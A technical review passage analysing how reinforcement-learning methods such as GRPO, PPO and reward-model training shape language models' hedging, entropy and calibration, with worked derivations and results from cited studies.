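Let h be the probability that the model adds a hedge after a given answer, and let A be the advantage. A hedged sample moves the log-odds of hedging in proportion to A(1 − h), and an unhedged sample moves them in proportion to −Ah. In the example, the model hedged after two of its four wrong answers and one of its four right ones, so we can take h to be 0.5 after a wrong answer and 0.25 after a right one.

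| | Hedged responses | Unhedged responses | Total push on hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong answers (A = −1, h = 0.5) | 2 × (−1) × 0.5 = −1 | 2 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +1 | 0 |
| After right answers (A = +1, h = 0.25) | 1 × 1 × 0.75 = +0.75 | 3 × 1 × (−0.25) = −0.75 | 0 |

The pushes cancel in both cases, and this doesn't depend on the numbers. Once the model has written its answer, the advantage A is the same whatever word w comes next. The expected update from that word is

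A × Σ π(w) ∇log π(w) = A × Σ ∇π(w) = A × ∇1 = 0,

where π(w) is the probability of the word and ∇log π(w), called the score, is the direction in which the model's weights must change to make the word more likely. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the sum of their gradients is zero. The result holds even if the same weights control hedging after right and wrong answers. It also survives GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the eight answers determine all eight advantages and the hedges can't affect them. Han and Hu use the same identity to explain why subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

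The argument requires that words after the answer can't affect it. This holds because these models are built so that each token depends only on the tokens before it. *GRAIL* (2026), which weights tokens by their influence on the final answer, measures almost no influence from the tokens after it.

### Where pressure on hedging can come from

A hedge that comes before the answer can change it, and then the cancellation fails. In reasoning traces from four models, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that "wait" was the most frequent marker of uncertainty (73.0%), followed by "maybe" (32.9%). Such words often lead to another check. If responses are right with probability q₁ after the hedge and q₀ without it, the expected push on the log-odds of hedging, before any division by the standard deviation, is

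h(1 − h)(q₁ − q₀).

Outcome training makes "wait, let me check" more common if the phrase raises the chance of success, say from 50% to 60%, and rarer if it wastes tokens and lowers that chance. Wang and colleagues found that a GRPO-trained model used fewer such phrases on AIME 2025 than the original model did. Training would have this effect if rechecking had stopped helping on the training problems, but we can't tell from a count of phrases whether it had.

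Replacing an answer with "I don't know" is the extreme case, because it sets q₁ to zero. The push is then −h(1 − h)q₀, which is negative whenever a guess has any chance of success. This agrees with the incentive argument and also gives the size of the effect. For a stranger's birthday, q₀ is 1/365, so the pressure to guess is tiny. It is much stronger on questions the model can often answer. If models learn to guess at birthdays, the habit may mostly carry over from questions where guessing worked.

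Even when the model writes the hedge after the answer, the updates for and against hedging cancel only on average. For example, training on a batch in which the model happened to hedge after three of its four wrong answers would make hedging less likely.

Reusing samples can also break the cancellation. Many training runs make several updates from one batch, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this, but clipping, which limits the ratio's effect, interferes with the correction. Suppose the limit is 1.2 and the first update raised the probability of a hedge from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5. Hedged samples with right answers then stop contributing, while unhedged samples with right answers continue to push hedging down. Han and Hu show that once an algorithm limits the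 ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. They also point out that the old and new probabilities can differ without reuse, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

Another source is length normalization. The standard GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so adding a 10-token hedge to a 100-token response lowers the weight per token from 1/100 to 1/110. This shrinks both the reward for hedged right answers and the penalty for hedged wrong ones. It therefore discourages hedges after right answers and encourages them after wrong ones, which should, if anything, help calibration.

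None of these routes can directly explain the rise in stated confidence that Damani and colleagues measured, because their training runs contained no confidence scores to reward or punish. The increase must be a side effect of changes to other tokens, which the model produces with the same weights it uses to state its confidence.

### When the final token only repeats a decision

Token confidence is different, because the answer's tokens do affect the reward. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the model reasons briefly and then gives its decision as a single token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". They defined confidence as the probability of that token.

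They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples per task. The tasks were common-sense multiple choice and sorting messages into safe and unsafe. For each task, they also tested the models on a dataset they hadn't used in training. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to output the right label directly, without reasoning. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three models. The last column shows results for a modified version of GRPO they propose.

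| Dataset | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

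GRPO lowered ECE on every dataset, but only because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, that sum was 97.5% before GRPO and 98.5% after. So the models were already overconfident before GRPO, and they remained so afterward.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the decision was right. The researchers conclude, correctly, that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. But a correctness reward wouldn't have favoured such responses anyway. The researchers expect that GRPO would raise even a calibrated probability of 0.7 whenever the answer was right.

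They then tested where the decision comes from. They took questions that the model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the label that the inserted reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They argue that the decision token only extracts a conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so its probability measures how clearly the text points to a label rather than how likely the label is to be right.

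This is strong evidence about these models, since the inserted reasoning wasn't about the question being asked. It suggests that any remaining doubt lies earlier, in which line of reasoning the model happens to follow, and would be visible only across several sampled responses. The comparison with supervised training is harder to interpret, because the supervised models didn't reason, and their better calibration may come from that rather than from the training method. The researchers also picked the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which probably inflates every trained model's results.

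Their modification removes the GRPO update from the decision token and trains that token separately. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. The researchers chose equal probabilities over a harsher penalty to keep the final label from flipping and contradicting the reasoning. ECE fell compared with ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.084. Accuracy was mostly preserved, but on CommonsenseQA it fell by 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for the 8-billion one.

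Training on these targets should leave the model overconfident. If a decision is right with probability p and there are K options, the average target for the chosen label is p + (1 − p)/K. A decision with a 60% chance of being right should end up with 80% confidence when there are two options, and 68% when there are five. Confidence would still rise with p, so a later correction could remove the excess.

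Rescaling may be enough without the modification. When the researchers rescaled the scores of ordinary GRPO models with isotonic regression, using part of the moderation data, ECE was lower than with the modification alone in five of six comparisons. This favours the sceptic's view that rescaling can repair the damage. However, the paper measures calibration error, not AUROC, and rescaling can lower ECE by giving every answer roughly the same middling score. Using both methods gave a lower ECE than rescaling alone in five of the six comparisons.

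### Rewards that favour confident wording

The cancellation argument assumes that hedging doesn't affect the reward. But in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. This model takes the whole response as input, including any statement of confidence.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor confident wording. They made two copies of each response in a standard test set, which pairs better responses with worse ones, and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. A reward model called ArmoRM rated the confident copy higher for 2,884 of the better responses and the doubtful copy higher for 89. For the worse responses, where doubt was appropriate, it still rated the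 confident copy higher by 2,598 to 374. Another model, Tulu-2-DPO, had a weaker bias and rated the confident copy higher about 60% of the time for both better and worse responses.

The bias toward high confidence scores was strong enough to outweigh differences in response quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the better response in 2,737 pairs and the worse one in 231. When the worse response had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, it preferred the worse response in 1,754 pairs and the better one in 1,198.

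Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with PPO in two ways. In one run, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and an ordinary reward model scored the responses. On the science questions of SciQ, answered without reasoning, AUROC was 0.607 before training, 0.651 after the first run and 0.505 after the second. On CommonsenseQA it was 0.589, 0.582 and 0.511. The second run removed nearly all the information from the model's confidence scores. Mistral-7B hardly changed on CommonsenseQA with the same training (0.560, 0.559 and 0.567), so the size of the effect depends on the model, the reward model or both.

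They propose two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it rewards high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The second removes the confidence score s from the response, computes a reward r for the rest, and adds 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5), where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and s runs from 0 to 1. On CommonsenseQA, again without reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second. AUROC was 0.557 and 0.584 with the two remedies, no better than before training, so they brought the overall level of confidence closer to accuracy without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The second remedy also isn't a proper scoring rule. Its bonus is linear in s, so a model maximizes it by stating a confidence of 0 or 1, even when its real chance of being right is 60%.

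## The view that maximizing reward concentrates probability

A second explanation is that maximizing reward itself erodes expressed uncertainty. Any probability that a policy assigns to wrong responses lowers its expected reward, so training should keep reducing that probability until the policy is nearly certain. Ma, Wen and colleagues call overconfidence a "structural consequence" of scoring whole responses in this way. They argue first that training concentrates probability, and second that concentrated probability becomes misplaced confidence.

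### A linear objective with many optima

For a single question, the expected outcome reward is the total probability that the policy π puts on correct responses:

J = Σ π(y), summed over all correct responses y.

This objective is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point from a wrong response to a correct one always raises J by 0.01, however certain the policy already is. A policy that puts all its probability on one correct response therefore gets the maximum, J = 1. The Brier score, by contrast, is best at the true probability, and any further certainty makes it worse.

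Ma, Wen and colleagues go further, claiming in their Proposition 4.1 that, without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof treats the problem as a linear program, which means maximizing a linear function over a region with flat sides and corners. Here the region contains every possible probability distribution, and its corners are the policies that always give the same response. A standard theorem guarantees that at least one corner is optimal. But the proposition is true only if every policy that isn't a corner is worse, which requires the question to have exactly one correct response.

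Suppose a model can answer the question about primes between 100 and 150 in three ways. It can test each number and answer 10, use a sieve and answer 10, or guess 9. Policies with probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) all score J = 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in general, any distribution that covers only correct responses is optimal. Since a response is a whole text, almost every question has a huge number of correct ones, if only because the wording can vary. The objective increases when probability moves from wrong responses to correct ones, but it does not depend on how probability is divided among the correct ones.

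Certainty about a correct answer isn't overconfidence, so Ma, Wen and colleagues also need to explain how a model becomes certain of wrong answers. A network's outputs change gradually with its input, so near-certainty on a training question should carry over to similar questions, even though the correct answer can change abruptly. A model that has become certain that there are 10 primes between 100 and 150 may be just as certain that there are 10 between 100 and 152, where the correct answer is 11.

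This step is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish how much overconfidence to expect. Continuity guarantees near-certainty only for inputs that are similar enough, and the paper doesn't estimate how similar they must be. The argument is also about the probabilities of responses, so it doesn't directly predict the confidence a model expresses.

### How training breaks the tie

If all mixtures of correct responses are equally good, a collapse onto one of them has to come from the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized version of that path, with exact gradients and tiny steps. Each outcome has its own logit, the raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. For two outcomes with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages aᵢ and aⱼ, they find

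d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Two correct outcomes have the same positive advantage, but the gradient weights each by its own probability. The more likely outcome comes up more often and gets more reinforcement, so the gap between their probabilities grows.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and describe the growth of the ratio as exponential. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ratio grows more slowly than that, because the advantage of a correct response equals the remaining probability of error, which shrinks as training succeeds. For example, if two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.5, the more likely correct response has 60% of the total probability of correct responses. Solving the equation shows that its share rises to 83% by the time the error rate falls to 1%, and to about 97% at an error rate of 0.01%. The collapse does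 occur in this model, but it is only partial if training stops at a realistic error rate.

The collapse also depends on the learning rule. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the weights. It raises the logits of all correct responses by the same amount, so training would filter out the wrong responses while the favourite in the example kept exactly 60% of the probability on correct ones. Developers rarely use this method for language models because it requires a lot of computation, but it shows that maximizing expected reward does not by itself have to reduce a policy to one response.

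When no response starts ahead, chance can determine which one the policy comes to favour. Lochab and colleagues built a toy policy over 20 tokens, three of them correct, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. When the three correct tokens started with equal probabilities, the policy still collapsed towards one of them in all five runs. It favoured one token in three runs and each of the others in one. Random sampling had given one token a small lead, and later updates amplified it. When the three started in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed towards the initially most probable token every time. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also offers a formal proof that reinforcement learning reduces diversity, through what it calls a selection bias and a reinforcement bias.

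A response whose probability falls far enough below the others' may never recover, because the policy stops sampling it. Even at a probability of 1%, a response appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

The toy experiment exaggerates how far this feedback loop can go on any one question. It updated the policy on the same question 300 times, whereas Lochab and colleagues made only two passes over the training problems in their language-model runs. In a real model, any such loop has to work mostly through habits that apply across many questions, such as a preference for algebra over drawing a diagram.

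A model can also lose alternative correct solutions without becoming overconfident. Two derivations that both end in "10" give the same answer, so dropping one in favor of the other doesn't change the model's confidence in 10. Losing that variety might still make agreement among samples a weaker check, since ten responses that use the same method can all contain the same mistake.

The equation also implies that the likelier of two wrong answers loses probability relative to the other, because both have negative advantages. Exact maximization therefore acts most strongly against the model's most likely error and leaves the remaining errors more evenly spread. On a question that the model sometimes gets right, it should not produce a confident wrong answer.

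### When entropy falls and when it rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a formula for how one update changes a policy's entropy. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, every option a in a given context has its own logit z(a). The entropy is H = −Σ p(a) log p(a). A small change Δz in the logits changes each probability by

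Δp(a) ≈ p(a) × (Δz(a) − average Δz),

where the average weights each option by its probability. An option therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Since the changes in probability sum to zero, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp(a) log p(a) = −Cov(log p, Δz).

With natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the step size η times the option's advantage A. That gives

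ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p, A).

Entropy falls when the options with high advantages are already likely under the policy, and rises when they are unlikely.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.898. If the first answer is right, the average reward is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6 before any division by the standard deviation. The log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Because the average advantage is zero, the covariance is simply the average product of the two:

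0.6 × (−0.51) × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1.20) × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−2.30) × (−0.6) ≈ +0.23.

The table gives the result for each possible right answer, along with the exact entropy after a step of size 0.1.

| Right answer | Starting probability | Covariance | Entropy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | +0.23 | 0.874 (falls) |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.906 (rises) |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.912 (rises) |

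For a single right answer with probability p, the covariance simplifies to p(log p + H). Entropy therefore falls if p is above e⁻ᴴ, which is 0.41 in this example, and rises if p is below it. This means a model that starts out confidently wrong becomes less certain before it becomes confident in the right answer. If the third answer is right, continued training raises entropy to a peak of 1.06, when that answer has a probability of about 35%, and then lowers it towards zero.

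Ordinary policy gradient multiplies each logit's change by the option's probability, so Cui and colleagues give a second formula that replaces A with p × A. In the example, this makes the covariance +0.08 when the first answer is right and −0.02 when the third is. The signs don't change, but the rise in entropy is now much smaller relative to the fall, because the policy seldom samples the unlikely answer.

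To test the second formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single option. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and tracked the drop in entropy. It was larger on easy questions than on hard ones.

A positive covariance means that the responses to which a model assigns higher probability tend to be the correct ones. Cui and colleagues take the high values early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated and therefore safe to strengthen. If so, entropy falls because the model's probabilities already contained information about correctness. The formula explains why the model becomes more certain, but by itself it does not explain why certainty would exceed accuracy.

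### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also measured how fast entropy falls in practice. They trained 11 open base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Policy entropy dropped sharply in every run. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

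When they plotted accuracy R against policy entropy H, the points for each model lay close to a curve of the form

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. At zero entropy the curve gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on what the model can achieve. Because of the exponential, entropy buys less accuracy as it runs out. Going from an entropy of 1.0 to 0.5 adds 1.07a to accuracy, while going from 0.5 to zero adds only 0.65a.

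For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms that estimate advantages in different ways gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. If that holds more widely, the relationship doesn't depend on GRPO's advantage formula.

The tight fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't establish that the policy trades entropy for reward, as Cui and colleagues describe it. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other will produce a smooth curve whether or not the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. A better test is to change entropy directly and see whether accuracy follows. When the researchers did this by limiting the updates to a few influential tokens, their methods raised both entropy and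 accuracy, but they found no consistent relationship between the level of entropy and performance.

They also caution that the curve may not be universal, since other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data from other policies. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) provides a counterexample. It trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer was rewarded, entropy dropped sharply and responses became short. Adding a reward for format kept entropy higher and responses close to their original length. Both versions reached similar accuracy.

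The extra entropy in that experiment doesn't seem to have reflected more careful thought. With the format reward, nearly every response contained Python code, up from 35.1% for the base model, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

### Which tokens lower entropy

An update changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so researchers can also study which tokens lower entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort tokens into four cases by the token's probability and the sign of its advantage.

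| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response (positive advantage) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response (negative advantage) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Rewarding a likely token concentrates the distribution further, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. Penalties do the reverse, because penalizing a likely token frees probability for the other tokens, while penalizing an unlikely one adds probability to tokens that are already likely. In the approximation that Hao and colleagues use, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e⁻ᴴ, where H is now the entropy at that position. This is the same threshold as in the three-answer example.

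Suppose the model is choosing the first word of its next sentence, and "So" has a probability of 0.6, "Then" 0.3 and "Wait" 0.1. If the model picks "Wait" and the response is right, the update makes "Wait" more likely and raises entropy at this position, whereas if the response is wrong, the update makes "Wait" rarer and lowers entropy. Either way, the effect on entropy does not depend on whether doubt was appropriate at that point.

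Hao and colleagues tested the scheme by training only on correct responses or only on wrong ones. Entropy collapsed quickly in the first case and stayed high in the second. The policy samples likely tokens most often, so training on correct responses mainly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, while training on wrong responses mainly lowers it.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) appears to contradict this. It reports that, during the early phase of fast improvement, entropy loss came mainly from wrong responses. It also reports that entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task. The two results could both be right if many wrong responses contain unlikely, irrelevant tokens, such as a stray word in another language. Penalizing those tokens, the case in the bottom-right cell of the table, would lower entropy without removing any useful expression of doubt.

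The theory's precision is also in dispute. Hao and colleagues compared the estimate of entropy change used by Cui and colleagues with the measured change and found almost no correlation (−0.00006 to 0.05 across three models). Their own estimate had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.42, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. They attribute the earlier estimate's weakness to its assumption that all the questions in a batch have the same entropy. A covariance calculated over a whole batch of tokens is therefore a poor guide to what happens at any one of them, though this doesn't refute the covariance formula, which compares the options within a single context.

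Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated entropy changes over all tokens in each update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweighed entropy-raising ones. The imbalance was greatest in the first 50 steps. Policy entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 during those steps and was soon close to zero.

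They repeated the run with one update per batch instead of eight, and entropy fell in almost the same way. With a single update there are no outdated samples and no clipping, so neither can be the main cause of this collapse. The changes in the tally must sum to a negative number whenever entropy falls, so the tally shows which tokens are responsible but not why their effects fail to balance. The positive covariance that Cui and colleagues measured is a better candidate explanation. The model's preferred choices tend to lead to correct answers, so training mostly strengthens them.

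### Narrow wording and narrow answers

Most of these studies measure policy entropy as an average over tokens. That average can be very different from uncertainty about the final answer.

Imagine a model that begins every response with "First", "Let's" or "We", each with probability one third, and always ends with the answer 10. Its entropy at the first token is 1.10, but the entropy of its answers is zero. Now imagine one that picks between two methods with equal probability in its first token, then writes 499 more tokens deterministically. If the methods give different answers, the entropy of its answers is 0.69, but its average token entropy is only 0.69/500, or about 0.001. On a training chart of token entropy, the second model would look completely collapsed, even though it is still equally likely to give either answer.

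*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) splits the distribution over the next token into scaffolding, which gives the text its structure, and content. Uncertainty about scaffolding adds to token entropy but doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

Trained models show the same divergence. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each question in maths benchmarks, before and after outcome training, and calculated both kinds of entropy. For answer entropy, they grouped responses by final answer and put all unfinished responses in one group.

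| Model after outcome training | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Both models became less certain of their next token but much more consistent in their answers. An answer entropy of 1.61 corresponds to responses spread evenly over five answers, and 0.61 to fewer than two. Answer entropy fell in every comparison Wu and colleagues made, but token entropy rose for some models and fell for others.

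The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model. After training, Skywork had the lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but the higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50), and this was true on all five benchmarks. So token entropy, whether it collapses or stays stable, isn't good evidence of how much uncertainty about the answer a model has kept.

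Answer entropy can fall because a model is learning, since a model that finds the right answer more often also gives the same answer more often. To separate learning from lost diversity, Wu and colleagues sampled some models thousands of times per question and counted the questions each model solved at least once. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

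On a leg-counting puzzle task, the first version of ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts per question, however, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the ProRL model only 30%. Training had raised the average success rate but made some rare successes even rarer.

Further training doesn't always cause this loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, DAPO did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%). But with 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9% of the problems, compared with 63.2% for the starting model and 55.1% for DAPO. This pattern is what one would expect if maximizing reward caused the loss, but the two methods differ in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate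 maximization as the cause.

Questions that the model can't solve reveal the most about overconfidence. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models and found that answer entropy fell after outcome training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model had rarely or never answered correctly. On the harder questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. Judged by agreement among samples, they therefore became more confident in their wrong answers.

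Maximizing reward on those questions can't explain the consistency, because a group with no right response produces no update, and if a few responses are right, exact updates should weaken the most common error. The consistency must have carried over from questions where the preferred answer was usually right. Ma, Wen and colleagues assume this kind of spillover to get from certainty to overconfidence, and it supports their view better than the proposition about optimal policies does.

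## The view that biased advantage estimates are to blame

Bereket and Leskovec trace overconfidence to a step in GRPO that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. On their account, a model trained with a sound reward can still become overconfident, because the division overstates the advantage of extreme forecasts. If they are right, a developer could fix the problem just by leaving the division out.

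### Predicting a chance outcome

In their forecasting task, the model reads a question about an event and states the probability that it will happen. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. A forecast of 70% earns log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, so any overconfidence after training must come from somewhere other than the reward.

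For a synthetic test, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a true rate of "yes" picked at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers that produced a single token for each question, a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. After training with GRPO, it forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below.

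They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from a laboratory screen. The screen used CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen genes, to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes in cells. The model had to state the probability that lowering a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The effect was strong in half the examples, and the test questions were about genes not targeted in any training example.

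They compared GRPO with PPO, GRPO without the division, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide. AUROC here compares forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that didn't.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
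| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it only counts whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%. The drop in AUROC matters more because once every forecast is 0.01 or 0.99, a category with a true rate of 0.55 gets the same forecast as one with a rate of 0.95, and no later rescaling can separate them.

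The CRISPR comparison slightly understates how well GRPO can perform. Bereket and Leskovec tested all the algorithms at the training step where the others did best on validation data, but GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO in time would have produced a better model. Their choice of step is still fair for their purpose, which was to find out where the training leads.

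### How the division favours extreme forecasts

All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. The standard deviation of the group's rewards depends on whether the event happens, and GRPO divides by that standard deviation.

In a constructed example, the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains the forecasts 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't, mainly because the 0.9 forecast then earns a very low reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore inflates the differences between rewards much more when the event happens. The table gives each forecast's advantage, averaged over the two outcomes.

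| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Without the division, the true probability has the highest advantage and 0.9 has the lowest. The division gives 0.9 the highest advantage, and training then makes the correct forecast less likely.

For the general case, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. Let r(p̂, 1) be the reward for forecast p̂ if the event happens and r(p̂, 0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the policy's average rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations within a group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the expected advantage is

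p × (r(p̂, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(p̂, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

The true advantage is the same expression without σ₁ and σ₀. The approximation assumes large groups. For GRPO without the division, the expected advantage is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true one for any group size G. That factor is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't favour any of them.

Dividing by σ₁ and σ₀ has the same effect as changing the event's probability from p to

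p′ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

Because the reward is a proper scoring rule, the update now favours a forecast of p′. To see where this leads, suppose that the model's forecasts cluster tightly around some value q. Near q, the logarithm of the forecast changes at a rate of 1/q and the logarithm of its complement at a rate of 1/(1 − q), so σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio 1/q to 1/(1 − q). Substituting them gives

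p′ = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p = 0.7 and forecasts around 0.70, the favoured forecast is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.85. Once the model's forecasts reach 0.85, the favoured one is 0.93, then 0.97, then 0.99. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, as a person would by mistakenly counting the same evidence again. These rounds are a constructed illustration. In real training, the target moves continuously along with the forecasts.

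The illustration fits the synthetic results. The odds keep growing for any true probability above 0.5 and keep shrinking for any below it, so every category ends at one extreme or the other. The illustration also fits a simulation in which Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages for p = 0.7 under three policies. The estimates were close to correct when the policy's forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99. They overstated the advantage of extreme forecasts when the policy was concentrated around 0.7, and overstated it more when the policy was already overconfident.

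Using the Brier score as the reward doesn't help. Near q, its two spreads are again in the ratio (1 − q) to q, so the loop runs through the same values. In the appendix to their paper, Bereket and Leskovec report simulations that show the same pattern of overstated advantages. They suspect that this holds for all strictly proper scoring rules but don't prove it. For tightly clustered forecasts, it follows from the definition. If q is the true probability, the expected score must be flat at q, and for any smooth scoring rule this fixes the ratio of the two spreads at (1 − q) to q.

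### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

The bias doesn't always produce overconfidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. In the limit of large groups, the division replaces each outcome's true probability with that probability divided by the outcome's reward spread, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. The forecast stays undistorted only if all the spreads are equal. It becomes sharper if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, but other patterns can flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another.

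Flattening can happen even with two outcomes. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model's forecasts cluster around 0.3, the formula above gives a target of 0.5. The forecasts improve as they rise to 0.7 and become overconfident only after they pass it.

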